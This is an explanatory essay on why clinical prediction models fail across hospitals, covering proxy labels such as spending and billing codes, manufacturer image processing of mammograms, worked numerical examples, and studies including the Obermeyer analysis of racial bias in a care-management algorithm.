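# Proxy measures and vendor-specific preprocessing as causes of failure when clinical machine-learning models move between sites

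## Proxies, raw data and vendor processing

A clinical machine-learning model estimates something about a patient, such as the chance of a disease, from data that a hospital already holds. Its developers fit it to past patients whose outcomes they know, and doctors then use its estimates for new patients. Such models often do worse at hospitals other than the one that supplied the training data, partly because patients and treatment differ. They may also do worse because they learned from a proxy, a stand-in for the quantity that matters, or because a manufacturer's software has already transformed their input data.

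Suppose a health system wants to offer extra nursing support to the patients with the greatest medical need. Its records have no field for need, but they do show what each patient cost last year. The developers therefore train a model to predict spending, and the health system treats high predicted spending as high need. A very ill patient who seldom gets to see a doctor costs little, so the model ranks that patient low.

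The other case concerns mammograms, X-ray images of the compressed breast. The X-ray machine's software usually sharpens each image and adjusts its contrast for radiologists before a model checks it for cancer. Upgrading that software therefore changes the images even when the breasts haven't changed. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a retrospective study in which an AI reader began recalling about four times as many cases after an upgrade, though people could hardly see any difference in the images.

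The *target quantity* is what the user wants the model to predict or measure, such as medical need or whether a patient has sepsis (organ failure caused by a harmful response to infection). A *proxy* is a recorded variable that developers use in place of the target quantity or of a predictor that nobody measured directly. Spending in the example is a *proxy label*, a proxy that developers use as the outcome when they train or score the model. A *reference measurement* is the most direct measurement of the target quantity available, and is the standard for judging any proxy.

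A model's inputs can also include proxies, even when it predicts the right outcome. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test for lactate. The hospital database doesn't record the suspicion, but it records the order and its time. A model that takes the order as an input is indirectly using the doctor's suspicion, even before the test result is available.

Testing a model against reliable outcome data will expose a misleading proxy predictor, because the predictions will be wrong. But a misleading proxy label can go unnoticed for years, because developers tend to score a model against the same kind of label they trained it on.

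Some models use both a proxy label and processed images. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) trained networks to sort processed mammograms into dense and non-dense breasts. Dense tissue can mask a tumour, and women with more of it have a higher risk of breast cancer. The labels came from Volpara, a commercial program that calculates the percentage of breast volume made up of dense tissue. A woman's breasts counted as dense if Volpara's figure was above 9.37%, the cut-off for the top quarter of the study group. This figure is a proxy label, although Hickman and colleagues call it ground truth. It is a reasonable one, because radiologists who estimate density by eye disagree a good deal with one another and with their own earlier readings.

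### From the detector to the stored image

X-rays that get through the breast deposit energy in the detector, which turns it into electrical charge. Circuits convert the charge to a voltage and the voltage to a number, one for each pixel. Flynn (2006), in *Digital Image Processing in Radiography*, a set of teaching slides on digital X-ray imaging in general, goes through the next steps. Some pixels are dead or noisy, and the software fills them in from their neighbours. Every pixel also gives a small reading when no X-rays arrive at all (the dark image), and some pixels respond more strongly than others to the same exposure (which shows up in the gain image, an average of many exposures to a uniform beam). The software removes both effects with one formula, in which k is a constant that sets the overall scale:

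corrected value = k × (raw − dark) / (gain − dark)

Suppose two neighbouring pixels receive the same X-rays, but one records 1,100 and the other 940. If their dark values are 100 and 140, and their gain values are 2,100 and 1,740, both corrected values are half of k and the false difference disappears. Most systems then take the logarithm. Tissue weakens an X-ray beam exponentially, so a small lump afterwards changes the pixel value by the same amount whether it lies in a bright or a dark part of the image.

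Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, describe much the same corrections for mammography, sometimes with a correction for geometric distortion. These corrections produce the "for processing" image. The term comes from DICOM (2022), the standard for medical image files, which reserves it for images that have had their detector corrections but have not yet been processed for display.

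*Raw data* are the signal closest to the sensor that anyone can obtain before processing for display or summary. In mammography, this usually means the "for processing" image. Even raw data may include some corrections. The DICOM standard does not specify which detector corrections a manufacturer applies, and it notes that some systems must apply some before they can create an image file. Pixel scales also differ between manufacturers. In the general X-ray systems that Flynn surveyed, a tenfold rise in exposure added 1,000 to a Kodak pixel value and 1,250 to an Agfa one. Anyone who knows the two formulas can convert one scale into the other, but the differences introduced by later processing can't be converted this way.

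The "for processing" image covers a range of brightness far too wide for the human eye, so the machine compresses that range and adjusts the image to bring out the structures a radiologist looks for. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Practice Parameter for Determinants of Image Quality in Mammography*, last amended in 2023, lists the usual operations. Software finds the outline of the breast and evens out the brightness where the tissue thins towards the skin. It sharpens the specks of calcium that can signal cancer, smooths noise in areas that lack fine detail, and raises local contrast. The output is the "for presentation" image. *Vendor processing* is the manufacturer's whole transformation of raw data into the image or number that the hospital stores.

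These operations can alter the signs that readers rely on. Goldring and colleagues explain that a tumour generally has a fuzzy or spiky edge, while a benign structure such as a cyst has a sharp one. Sharpening or blurring can make the two look more alike. The American College of Radiology similarly warns that unsharp masking, which subtracts a blurred copy of the image to bring up detail, can give an indistinct mass a cleaner border than it has.

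Outsiders will struggle to find out exactly how an image was processed, because each manufacturer uses its own proprietary methods. DICOM does not specify the processing, so manufacturers record the details in private fields of the image file. Knowing the manufacturer does little to identify the processing, because on most systems a screening centre can choose among up to six distinct looks, according to Mackenzie and colleagues, and some manufacturers adjust the processing on site for each centre.

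Hospitals usually archive only the "for presentation" image. The American guideline requires them to keep it so that a radiologist can later reproduce what the original reader saw. The guideline encourages but does not require them to keep the raw "for processing" image too. The American College of Radiology estimates that a practice with 150,000 examinations a year produces 25 gigabytes a day without the "for processing" images, and considerably more with them. Hickman and colleagues attribute the lack of routine raw storage in the NHS Breast Screening Programme to cost. The machines can supply both types of image. Siemens Healthineers' *MAMMOMAT B.brilliant VA11 DICOM Conformance Statement* (2025) lists both among those that a current unit can create and send.

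### From the bedside to the billing code

A diagnosis goes through similar steps, but people do most of the processing. For example, a 70-year-old man arrives in an emergency department with a fever, a racing pulse and low blood pressure. A nurse charts the measurements. A doctor suspects that a urinary infection has spread, orders blood cultures and a lactate test, and starts antibiotics. The charted values and test results are about as close to the sensor as this kind of data gets.

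The doctor then writes a note that condenses several hours of observation into a few lines and names the problem, perhaps as "sepsis", "probable sepsis" or the older and vaguer "urosepsis". Another doctor with the same patient might write only "urinary tract infection" and describe the low blood pressure separately, and both notes could be correct.

After the man goes home, a coder reads the notes and translates them into codes from a standard classification, which the hospital uses to bill for the stay. The coder is not allowed to add a diagnosis based on alarming laboratory values that the clinician didn't interpret in the notes. Coding rules also affect what gets recorded. In the United States, "urosepsis" has no code, so the coder has to ask the doctor what the term meant, while "probable sepsis" at the end of an inpatient stay gets the same code as confirmed sepsis. The code then goes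 with the bill into insurers' files and research databases.

The code applies to the whole stay, so a developer building an early warning cannot tell from it when the sepsis began. It also does not record the doctor's doubt about the diagnosis. Unlike in the mammogram example, however, the hospital normally still has the vital signs, laboratory results and notes, and a team of clinicians can apply a written definition of sepsis to them to produce a reference measurement. Two reviewers will sometimes disagree about the same chart, so this measurement is imperfect, but it is the most direct one available. A developer who has only insurance claims cannot produce it.

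### Why developers accept the substitutes

Developers use proxy labels mostly to save labour. Machine learning generally benefits from large numbers of examples, and billing codes and spending totals already exist for every patient in machine-readable form. A developer can obtain 100,000 coded hospital stays in an afternoon. If an expert needs ten minutes to review each chart, labelling that many stays takes more than 16,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person.

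AI companies now design their mammography products around processed, or "for presentation", images. Mackenzie and colleagues attribute this mainly to what archives keep. Developers need mammograms from women whose later history is known, and they note that an image ideally counts as normal only once the woman has returned for another screening. The images are therefore several years old, and by then the processed version is generally the only one left.

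Lauritzen, von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Cross-vendor Mammographic Texture Models Using Augmentation-based Domain Adaptation* that raw mammograms are more alike across manufacturers than processed ones, which makes it easier to build a robust model. But they see limited clinical value in a model that depends on raw data, because clinics work with processed images. In *Deep learning-based breast region segmentation in raw and processed digital mammograms*, Verboom, Caballo and colleagues see a similar limitation in breast segmentation software that depends on raw data, especially for large retrospective studies.

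This argument is weaker than it looks. According to the American College of Radiology, computer-aided detection systems for mammography, which mark suspicious spots for the radiologist, most commonly use raw ("for processing") images. That seems to conflict with the 2026 account of current AI products. The guideline probably describes older software, but if so, that software shows that a clinic can feed raw images to a program as the machine produces them. Mackenzie and colleagues see a strong case for training on raw images too, since they may hold more information and should change less from one upgrade to the next. But developers lack a large stock of old raw images to train on, so hospitals would first have to start saving them.

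### How to score a model

An example with eight imaginary patients can show how the usual performance measures work and how a proxy label can affect them. The model predicts each patient's risk of sepsis. Experts have reviewed every chart, and the hospital has billed for every stay.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Sepsis on chart review | Sepsis billing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | yes | yes |
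| B | 0.70 | no | yes |
| C | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| D | 0.30 | yes | no |
| E | 0.20 | no | no |
| F | 0.10 | no | no |
| G | 0.10 | no | no |
| H | 0.10 | no | no |

The *decision threshold* is the score above which the model flags a patient. At a threshold of 0.50, it flags A, B and C. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Chart review found that A, C and D had sepsis, and the model flagged A and C, so its sensitivity is two out of three, or 67%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here four out of five, or 80%.

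The *AUC* (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. Three patients with sepsis and five without make fifteen pairs. The model orders thirteen of them correctly, all except those where B outranks C and D, so its AUC is 13/15, or 0.87.

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The three flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 0.73, and two of them had sepsis. The other five average 0.16, and one of them had sepsis. With groups this small, the observed frequencies could not be closer to the predictions.

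Some of these measures can change while others stay the same. Halving every score leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.87. But no patient's score now exceeds 0.50, so sensitivity drops to zero, and the predicted risks add up to 1.5 cases where there were three. A change in image processing that shifts a model's scores could cause similar errors without changing the AUC.

Scoring the original predictions against the billing codes gives perfect sensitivity, specificity and AUC, because the model flags patients A, B and C, and only those three have the code. Patient D had sepsis, but neither the model nor the coder picked it up, so D now counts as a true negative.

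### Stand-ins at a new site

A *site* is a place and a period, with its own patients, equipment, software versions and recording habits, so a hospital that has just upgraded its mammography software counts as a new site. *Transport* is the use of a model at a site other than the one where it was developed. Hospitals cannot avoid stand-ins altogether, since even a chart review depends on what somebody wrote down and even a "for processing" image has already been corrected. They therefore have to decide when a stand-in is good enough for use at another site. They usually do this by *local validation*, which means testing the model on data from the site that will use it, but a hospital that tested the model in the table against its own billing codes would find nothing wrong.

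## Why a proxy or a processing step that works at one site can fail at another

A billing code can be wrong about a patient in two ways. The hospital may fail to code someone who has the disease, or it may code someone who doesn't. The code's sensitivity, a, and its specificity, b, measure how often it avoids each of these errors. If a group of patients has a true risk p, the share of them with a code is

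recorded rate = ap + (1 − b)(1 − p)

The first term counts the real cases that the hospital codes, and the second counts the patients it codes by mistake.

Suppose two hospitals have similar patients, 10% of whom have sepsis, and the sepsis code has a specificity of 99% at both. The first hospital codes 80% of its cases, so its recorded rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 8.9%. The second codes only 30% of its cases, so its recorded rate is 3.9%. A model that fits the first hospital's codes perfectly will predict an average risk of 8.9% at the second, more than twice the recorded rate. The model will appear to overestimate risk, although its average prediction is closer to the true rate of 10%. An analyst who scaled the predictions down to match the local codes would make them less accurate.

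### Errors that depend on the patient

In this example the hospitals miss cases at random. The model can then still rank patients correctly, because the recorded rate rises with the true risk whenever a + b is greater than 1. (If a + b equals 1, a sick patient is no more likely to get the code than a healthy one, and the code is useless.)

But how completely a hospital codes a diagnosis often depends on who the patient is. Suppose there are no false positives, and patients in one group have a 20% risk of diabetes but seldom see a doctor, so the hospital codes only 40% of their cases. Patients in another group have a 12% risk and regular check-ups, and the hospital codes 90% of their cases. The recorded rates are 8% and 10.8%, so a model that predicts the codes perfectly puts the two groups in the wrong order. At a second hospital that codes 60% of cases in both groups, the recorded rates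 are 12% and 7.2%, and the model will rank patients badly even when judged against that hospital's codes. The ranking was just as wrong at the first hospital, but nobody could have detected the error from the codes there.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the formula still holds when a and b vary from patient to patient. They also prove that the ranking stays correct if, roughly, the errors depend only on a patient's risk and are most common where the true risk is near 50%, with one further technical condition. Doctors who mostly miss borderline cases might meet these conditions, but those who mostly miss uninsured patients would not.

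Even a correct ranking doesn't determine where to put the decision threshold. Menon and colleagues consider the case where a patient's label has the same probability f of being wrong in either direction. The true risk is then above a threshold t exactly when the recorded risk is above t + f(1 − 2t). If doctors want to treat everyone with a true risk above 10%, the cut-off on recorded risk should be 14% for patients whose labels are wrong 5% of the time, and 26% for those whose labels are wrong 20% of the time. The cut-off is the same for everyone only when the threshold on true risk is 50%, and an alert for a dangerous disease will often need a much lower threshold.

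Insurance is one plausible reason for uneven coding. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) models diabetes as a scale of severity. A person has the disease above one threshold but is diagnosed only above a higher one, and this second threshold is higher still for people without insurance. The paper also shows that in linear regression, if the gap between the proxy and the truth is correlated with a predictor, the model's errors will be too. More records won't fix this, because the regression still converges to the wrong answer.

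### The same signal through different software

Vendor processing can cause a model to fail even when every label is correct. Suppose a network is trained on images processed by manufacturer A's software, and a hospital then gives it images processed by manufacturer B's. The patients and their raw data could be identical, but the new images have been transformed in a way that was absent from the training data. The hospital can't fully undo the processing, because smoothing permanently removes fine detail.

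The harm from a change in processing depends on how it changes the model's scores. Suppose that at the first site the scores of women without cancer follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and those of women with cancer follow N(2,1). A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the women without cancer. The table gives the results at that threshold for three hypothetical changes in processing.

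| Change in the scores | Women without cancer flagged | Women with cancer flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| All scores rise by 0.6 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
| All scores fall by 0.6 | 1% | 40% | 0.92 |
| Mean for women with cancer falls from 2 to 1 | 5% | 26% | 0.76 |

A uniform rise triples the false alarms without changing the AUC. This could explain the jump in recalls after a software upgrade that Mackenzie and colleagues cite. A clinic would at least notice the extra work. A uniform fall is more dangerous, because the clinic sees fewer false alarms and may mistake that for an improvement, while the missed cancers are discovered only later. Moving the threshold by 0.6 fully corrects either shift.

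Changing the threshold cannot fix the case in the last row, because cancers have become harder to tell from normal tissue. This might happen if sharpening gave tumours the clean borders of cysts. The share of healthy women flagged is still 5%, so a clinic that monitored only false alarms would not notice the problem.

In practice, a hospital may also upgrade only some of its machines. If half the women in the example are imaged on upgraded machines that raise the scores by 0.6, the AUC for all the women together falls only from 0.92 to 0.91. Few people would investigate such a small drop, but the upgraded machines would produce three times as many false alarms as the others.

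### Where the site enters the data

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, offer a causal diagram that covers both problems. The diagram starts with a chain from the causes of a disease to the disease and then to its effects. In a heart attack, a blood clot blocks an artery, heart muscle dies, and the patient has chest pain and releases cardiac enzymes into the blood. Hospitals record most of this chain only indirectly, through observations such as laboratory results, images, notes and billing codes.

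The site affects the diagram in three places. Diet, genes and medication differ between populations, so the causes are more common at some sites than at others. Instruments, staff and financial incentives affect how a hospital measures and records a patient's condition. Decisions about what to measure and when also often depend on what a doctor already suspects.

A model has to work from observations, which carry traces of the site. If it could work from the causes and effects themselves, the site would add no information about the disease. Lasko and colleagues note that a powerful model can learn what it means that a particular machine took an X-ray, or that a laboratory test took place at a weekend. A billing code is also an observation, so using one as a label lets the site influence the label as well as the inputs.

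Lasko and colleagues divide the sources of failure into *experimental* ones, which developers can control, and *inherent* ones, which come from the way clinical data arise. They list four experimental sources:

- A model may overfit, which means that it relies on patterns that occur in the training data only by chance.
- The training data may leak information that won't exist when doctors use the model. If developers follow sepsis patients only until the sepsis begins but follow everyone else until discharge, then coming off a ventilator becomes a sign of not having sepsis.
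- The new site may define a variable differently, or use another identifier for the same laboratory test.
- Users may ask a question that the model was never meant to answer.

A pneumonia model from 1997 shows how an accurate label can be a poor proxy. Its developers wanted to know which patients could safely stay at home, but their data recorded only how patients fared with the usual hospital care. Patients with asthma survived more often than other patients because doctors were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. The model therefore rated them as low-risk, though they would have been in much more danger at home.

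The inherent sources are differences in how common the causes of disease are and in how each site observes and records its patients. Proxies and vendor processing can introduce either inherent problems or ones a developer can correct. For example, a developer can correct a mismatch between two written definitions of sepsis, but can't make another hospital's coders more thorough. Lasko and colleagues expect inherent sources to explain many failures, but they know of no experiment that has measured how much each kind of source contributes.

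A model can do better at a new site simply because more of the patients there have an easily recognised form of the disease. A good result at the new site is therefore weak evidence that the proxy works there.

### When better prediction of the proxy makes things worse

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides model building into measurement and prediction. In the measurement step, developers choose a proxy for the quantity they want to predict, often just by picking a column in a database. In the prediction step, they fit a model to that proxy. Developers usually test the model on records held out from training, but this tests only the prediction step, because those records contain the same proxy.

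Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare, in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy with perfect accuracy and asks what could still go wrong. The model in the eight-patient example predicted its proxy perfectly and still missed a patient with sepsis.

The formula at the start of this section covers outcome measurement error, one of five sources of bias that they list. The others arise when a medical decision affects the outcome:

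- In *intervention effects*, treatment changes what happens next. Early antibiotics may prevent sepsis, and the record then shows a patient who never had it.
- With *selective labels*, the record shows the outcome only under the decision that the doctor took.
- *Selection bias* arises because doctors treat some kinds of patient more readily than others, so the untreated patients are not typical.
- *Confounding* arises when a doctor acts on something that is not in the record and that also affects the outcome, such as how ill the patient looks.

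All of these depend on how doctors treat patients, so they can change between sites even if coding doesn't.

Developers might hope to make up for a poor label by adding more predictors. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that this can backfire. Their condition compares patients who are alike on all the other predictors. If the new predictor goes with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse, then adding it generally makes predictions of the true outcome worse. (This version of the result assumes that the prediction changes in a straight line with the new predictor.)

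It may seem strange that a predictor could point in opposite directions, but differences in coding can easily cause it. Suppose two clinics have 1,000 patients each, and 200 at each clinic are ill in any given year. Half of the ill patients are ill again the next year, and so are one in eight of the others. The first clinic codes 90% of its cases and the second codes 40%. Now consider only the patients who had no code last year:

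| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with no code last year | 820 | 920 |
| Of these, ill last year but missed | 20 | 120 |
| Will be ill next year | 13% | 17% |
| Will get a code next year | 12% | 7% |

A model that takes the clinic as an input will rate the first clinic's patients as riskier, although they are the safer group. A model without that input gives both groups the same score, about 9%, which is too low for both. On average, its scores are as far from the truth as the other model's, but they don't reverse the order of the groups, and the largest error is 8 percentage points instead of 10. The proof uses squared errors, which give large misses extra weight, and by that measure the model without the clinic is better.

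Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a similar effect in synthetic health insurance records, which Obermeyer and colleagues had modelled on those of real patients. Zanger-Tishler's team trained two models to predict future medical spending, one with 150 predictors, including past spending and demographic details, and the other with only the 128 that described current health. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases a year later. Whatever the size of the care programme, the smaller model enrolled more of these high-need patients than the larger one did. It also enrolled more Black patients.

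If a proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the predictors, more information generally helps. But without a reference measurement, developers can calculate only how a predictor relates to the proxy and have to guess how it relates to the truth.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, used the same synthetic records to study fairness, checking whether patients of different races with the same risk score had the same outcomes. In a model that predicted spending without using race, White patients spent more than Black patients with the same score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race as a predictor made spending equal at the score where doctors would start to consider a patient for extra care. Someone who checked only spending would have thought this solved the problem, even though the gap in chronic conditions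 had widened.

They could detect this only because they had a second proxy that they assumed to be unbiased. That assumption is questionable because a patient needs to see a doctor to have a chronic condition diagnosed. If Black patients' conditions go undiagnosed more often, the real gap is larger than the one they found. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how to recognise a biased proxy when no unbiased one is available.

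### Conditions for a proxy to carry over

Mhasawade and colleagues compare racial groups, but the same reasoning applies to hospitals. Some proxies result from the target quantity, as a sepsis code results from sepsis. They call such a proxy unbiased if it depends on the patient's group only through the target quantity. Psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, has a condition of the same form called *measurement invariance*. A mathematics test is invariant if pupils of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever school they attend. A sepsis billing code meets the condition if similar patients with sepsis are equally likely to get the code at either hospital, and the same is true of similar patients without sepsis.

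The hospitals at the start of this section fail this condition because one codes 80% of its cases and the other 30%. A proxy can meet the condition and still mislead. If every hospital coded 40% of diabetes cases in patients who seldom see a doctor and 90% in those with regular check-ups, a model would transfer perfectly between hospitals but rank those patients wrongly at all of them.

A diagnosis code can have the same sensitivity and specificity at two sites and still mean different things. If a sepsis code has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, about 90% of coded patients have sepsis when the true prevalence is 10%, but only about 45% do when it is 1%. This matters when developers use the code as a predictor, because the model's accuracy then depends on how likely coded patients are to have the disease.

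Some proxies come before the quantity they stand in for. Researchers who can't wait ten years to count strokes may use blood pressure as a *surrogate outcome*. They learn from earlier patients' records how blood pressure relates to later strokes, and apply that relationship to the patients in a new trial. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this method. *Comparability* means that patients with the same surrogate values and background characteristics have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in the old data and the new. *Surrogacy* means that once these values and characteristics are known, the treatment a patient received gives no further information about the outcome.

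*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) treats both assumptions as kinds of invariance. Surrogacy is invariance between treated and untreated patients, and comparability is invariance between old and new experiments. Comparability is closer to the problem of moving a model between sites. A hospital that uses blood pressure only to predict strokes needs the relationship between the two to be the same in its own patients as in the developers' data. If it also wants to choose between treatments, it needs surrogacy too, because a drug that lowered blood pressure but caused strokes in some other way would look better than it was.

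Surrogacy can fail even if a treatment works entirely through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unrecorded factor may affect both the surrogate and the long-term outcome, making their relationship in the old data partly spurious. In the extreme case, known as the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the long-term outcome.

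Data can test all these conditions, but mostly only with the measurements that the proxy was supposed to replace:

| Condition | What it takes to test it |
|---|---|
| Invariance of a code between sites | Reference measurements at both sites, for patients with and without the code |
| Comparability | Long-term outcomes in both the old and the new data |
| Surrogacy | Long-term outcomes for treated and untreated patients in a trial |
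| Same scores after a change in image processing | The same raw images, processed both ways |

Only the image test can be run without knowing patients' true condition, but it requires raw images, which hospitals seldom keep.

According to *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025), if long-term outcomes show an error in the treatment effect predicted from a surrogate, then surrogacy or comparability has failed. But the absence of an error in one study doesn't mean that the same method will work in another. A hospital should be equally careful about a proxy that passed its test at another site.

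Without reference measurements, the records fit more than one explanation. Solving the formula for the true risk gives

p = (recorded rate − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

The second hospital's recorded rate of 3.9% implies a true prevalence of 10% if it codes 30% of its cases, but only 3.7% if it codes 80% of them. At 3.7%, the model really would overestimate risk. Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend using outside knowledge, such as public health research on undiagnosed diabetes, to narrow down quantities like a. When that knowledge is too limited, they suggest trying a range of values to see how much the predictions change. Here the implied prevalence changes almost threefold, so the hospital would need to review some charts.

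### The case for using local habits

Lasko and colleagues argue that removing all information that reflects a hospital's habits could ruin a model's performance, because almost every clinical observation depends partly on local practice. Doctors use this information too. A radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, as well as what it shows.

The lactate order from the previous section can predict sepsis well at one hospital and fail at another. Suppose doctors at one hospital order the test for 60% of patients with sepsis and 5% of the others, and 10% of patients have sepsis. A patient with an order then has a 57% chance of sepsis, compared with 10% for patients overall. If nurses at another hospital order the test for every new arrival, the order doesn't help distinguish patients with sepsis from the others, and the same model could give everyone a risk of 57%. The first hospital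 would have this problem too if it adopted the second one's policy.

Even at the first hospital, an alert based on a lactate test order may give the doctor no new information, because she already suspected sepsis when she ordered the test. The alert would be more useful to staff planning intensive care beds, who don't know what each doctor suspects.

Lasko and colleagues want to keep the local information but confine it to one part of the system. A *process model*, trained separately for each site, would estimate a patient's actual condition from the local records or images. A *disease model*, shared by all sites, would make predictions from that condition. They cite a system for retinal scans as a partial example. Its error rate was 5.5% on the type of scanner it was trained for and 46% on another type. The developers then retrained only the part that turns a scan into a map of tissue layers,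 and the error rate on the second type fell to 3%. That worked because people could label the tissue layers by hand. The equivalent for a whole hospital record is much harder to define.

In *Predicting with Proxies* (2018), Bastani argues that the differences between two sites often involve only a few predictors, so a hospital may not need to relearn much of a model trained elsewhere. In the diabetes data she studied, some hospitals recorded obesity as a diagnosis more often than others whose patients had similar body mass indexes. Her method starts with a model trained on plentiful data from elsewhere and uses a small local sample to correct it only for the predictors that differ.

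Training on many sites at once only partly solves the problem. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, describe a study that combined models from different healthcare databases and tested the combined model on a held-out database. That model ranked patients better, but its calibration was still poor. This result would be expected if the held-out database had its own recording rates, because data from other databases cannot supply those rates.

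When the label is a proxy, such as a hospital's billing codes, local retraining teaches a model to use local habits to predict the proxy more accurately. As the two clinics showed, this can make the model worse at finding the patients who are ill. The case for using local habits is therefore strongest when the hospital has reference measurements to train on.

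## Studies that check proxy labels against direct measurements

Some hospitals record both the proxy and a better measurement for at least some patients, so researchers can compare the two. They can take patients with the same score from a model trained on the proxy and check whether some are sicker than others. Or they can take patients with the same measured illness and check which of them received the proxy label. Researchers can make either comparison from existing records, without moving a model between hospitals.

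### Spending as a label for medical need

Hospitals and insurers in the United States commonly use commercial software that ranks patients by predicted spending to choose who enters "high-risk care management". These programs offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used software products.

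The algorithm predicts a patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs include diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

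Obermeyer and colleagues had scores, spending and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They first measured health by counting each patient's active chronic conditions.

The algorithm predicted spending well. At the median score, subsequent costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and the gap was about as small at other scores. The developer had trained the algorithm on national data, so its accurate cost predictions at this hospital would usually count as a successful transfer. But at the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

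The counts of chronic conditions come from diagnosis codes, which have their own weaknesses. The researchers also compared clinical measurements, which don't depend on a coder. At the same score, Black patients had higher systolic blood pressure (by 5.7 mmHg), more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol.

The cause was that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and that distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors also contribute, but their data can't separate these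 explanations. Whatever the reason, a model that predicts spending accurately for both groups will understate how ill the Black patients are.

The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulation, replacing White patients above the cut-off for automatic identification with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill in both groups. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which cannot be known in advance, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better label would achieve.

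A second experiment comes closer to that. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their labels, and none used race. In the table, "avoidable spending" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The first three columns of figures show the share of each outcome that occurred among the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

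| Label used in training | Total spending | Avoidable spending | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total spending to chronic conditions reduced the spending captured by about a quarter, raised the chronic conditions captured by about 40%, and nearly doubled the share of Black patients. A developer using only the first three columns could defend any of these labels.

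There was no sign that local retraining helped. The top group was 17.7% Black under the original algorithm, which was trained on national data, and 14.1% Black under the model retrained on this hospital's spending. The drop may mean little, because the first figure comes from the whole sample and the second from a third of it.

### The developer's response

When the researchers contacted the developer, UnitedHealth Group's Optum, the company repeated their analysis on almost 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, and kept the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The replication makes it unlikely that the problem was limited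 to one academic hospital.

New York regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company publicly replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". A 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database adds that Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were supposed to combine the score with other information, especially the doctor's expertise.

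Obermeyer and colleagues compared doctors' enrollment decisions with two other ways of choosing patients. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%. Doctors' expertise therefore corrected little of the bias at this hospital.

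### A different result in Medicare data

*Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) found no such gap in two other models that predict spending. Milliman, the actuarial firm that published the report, sells both models. The test used records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. It compared 135,247 Black people with an equal number of White people of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from one model, Black people averaged 21.5 chronic conditions and White people averaged 21.7. With the other model, both groups averaged 22.1.

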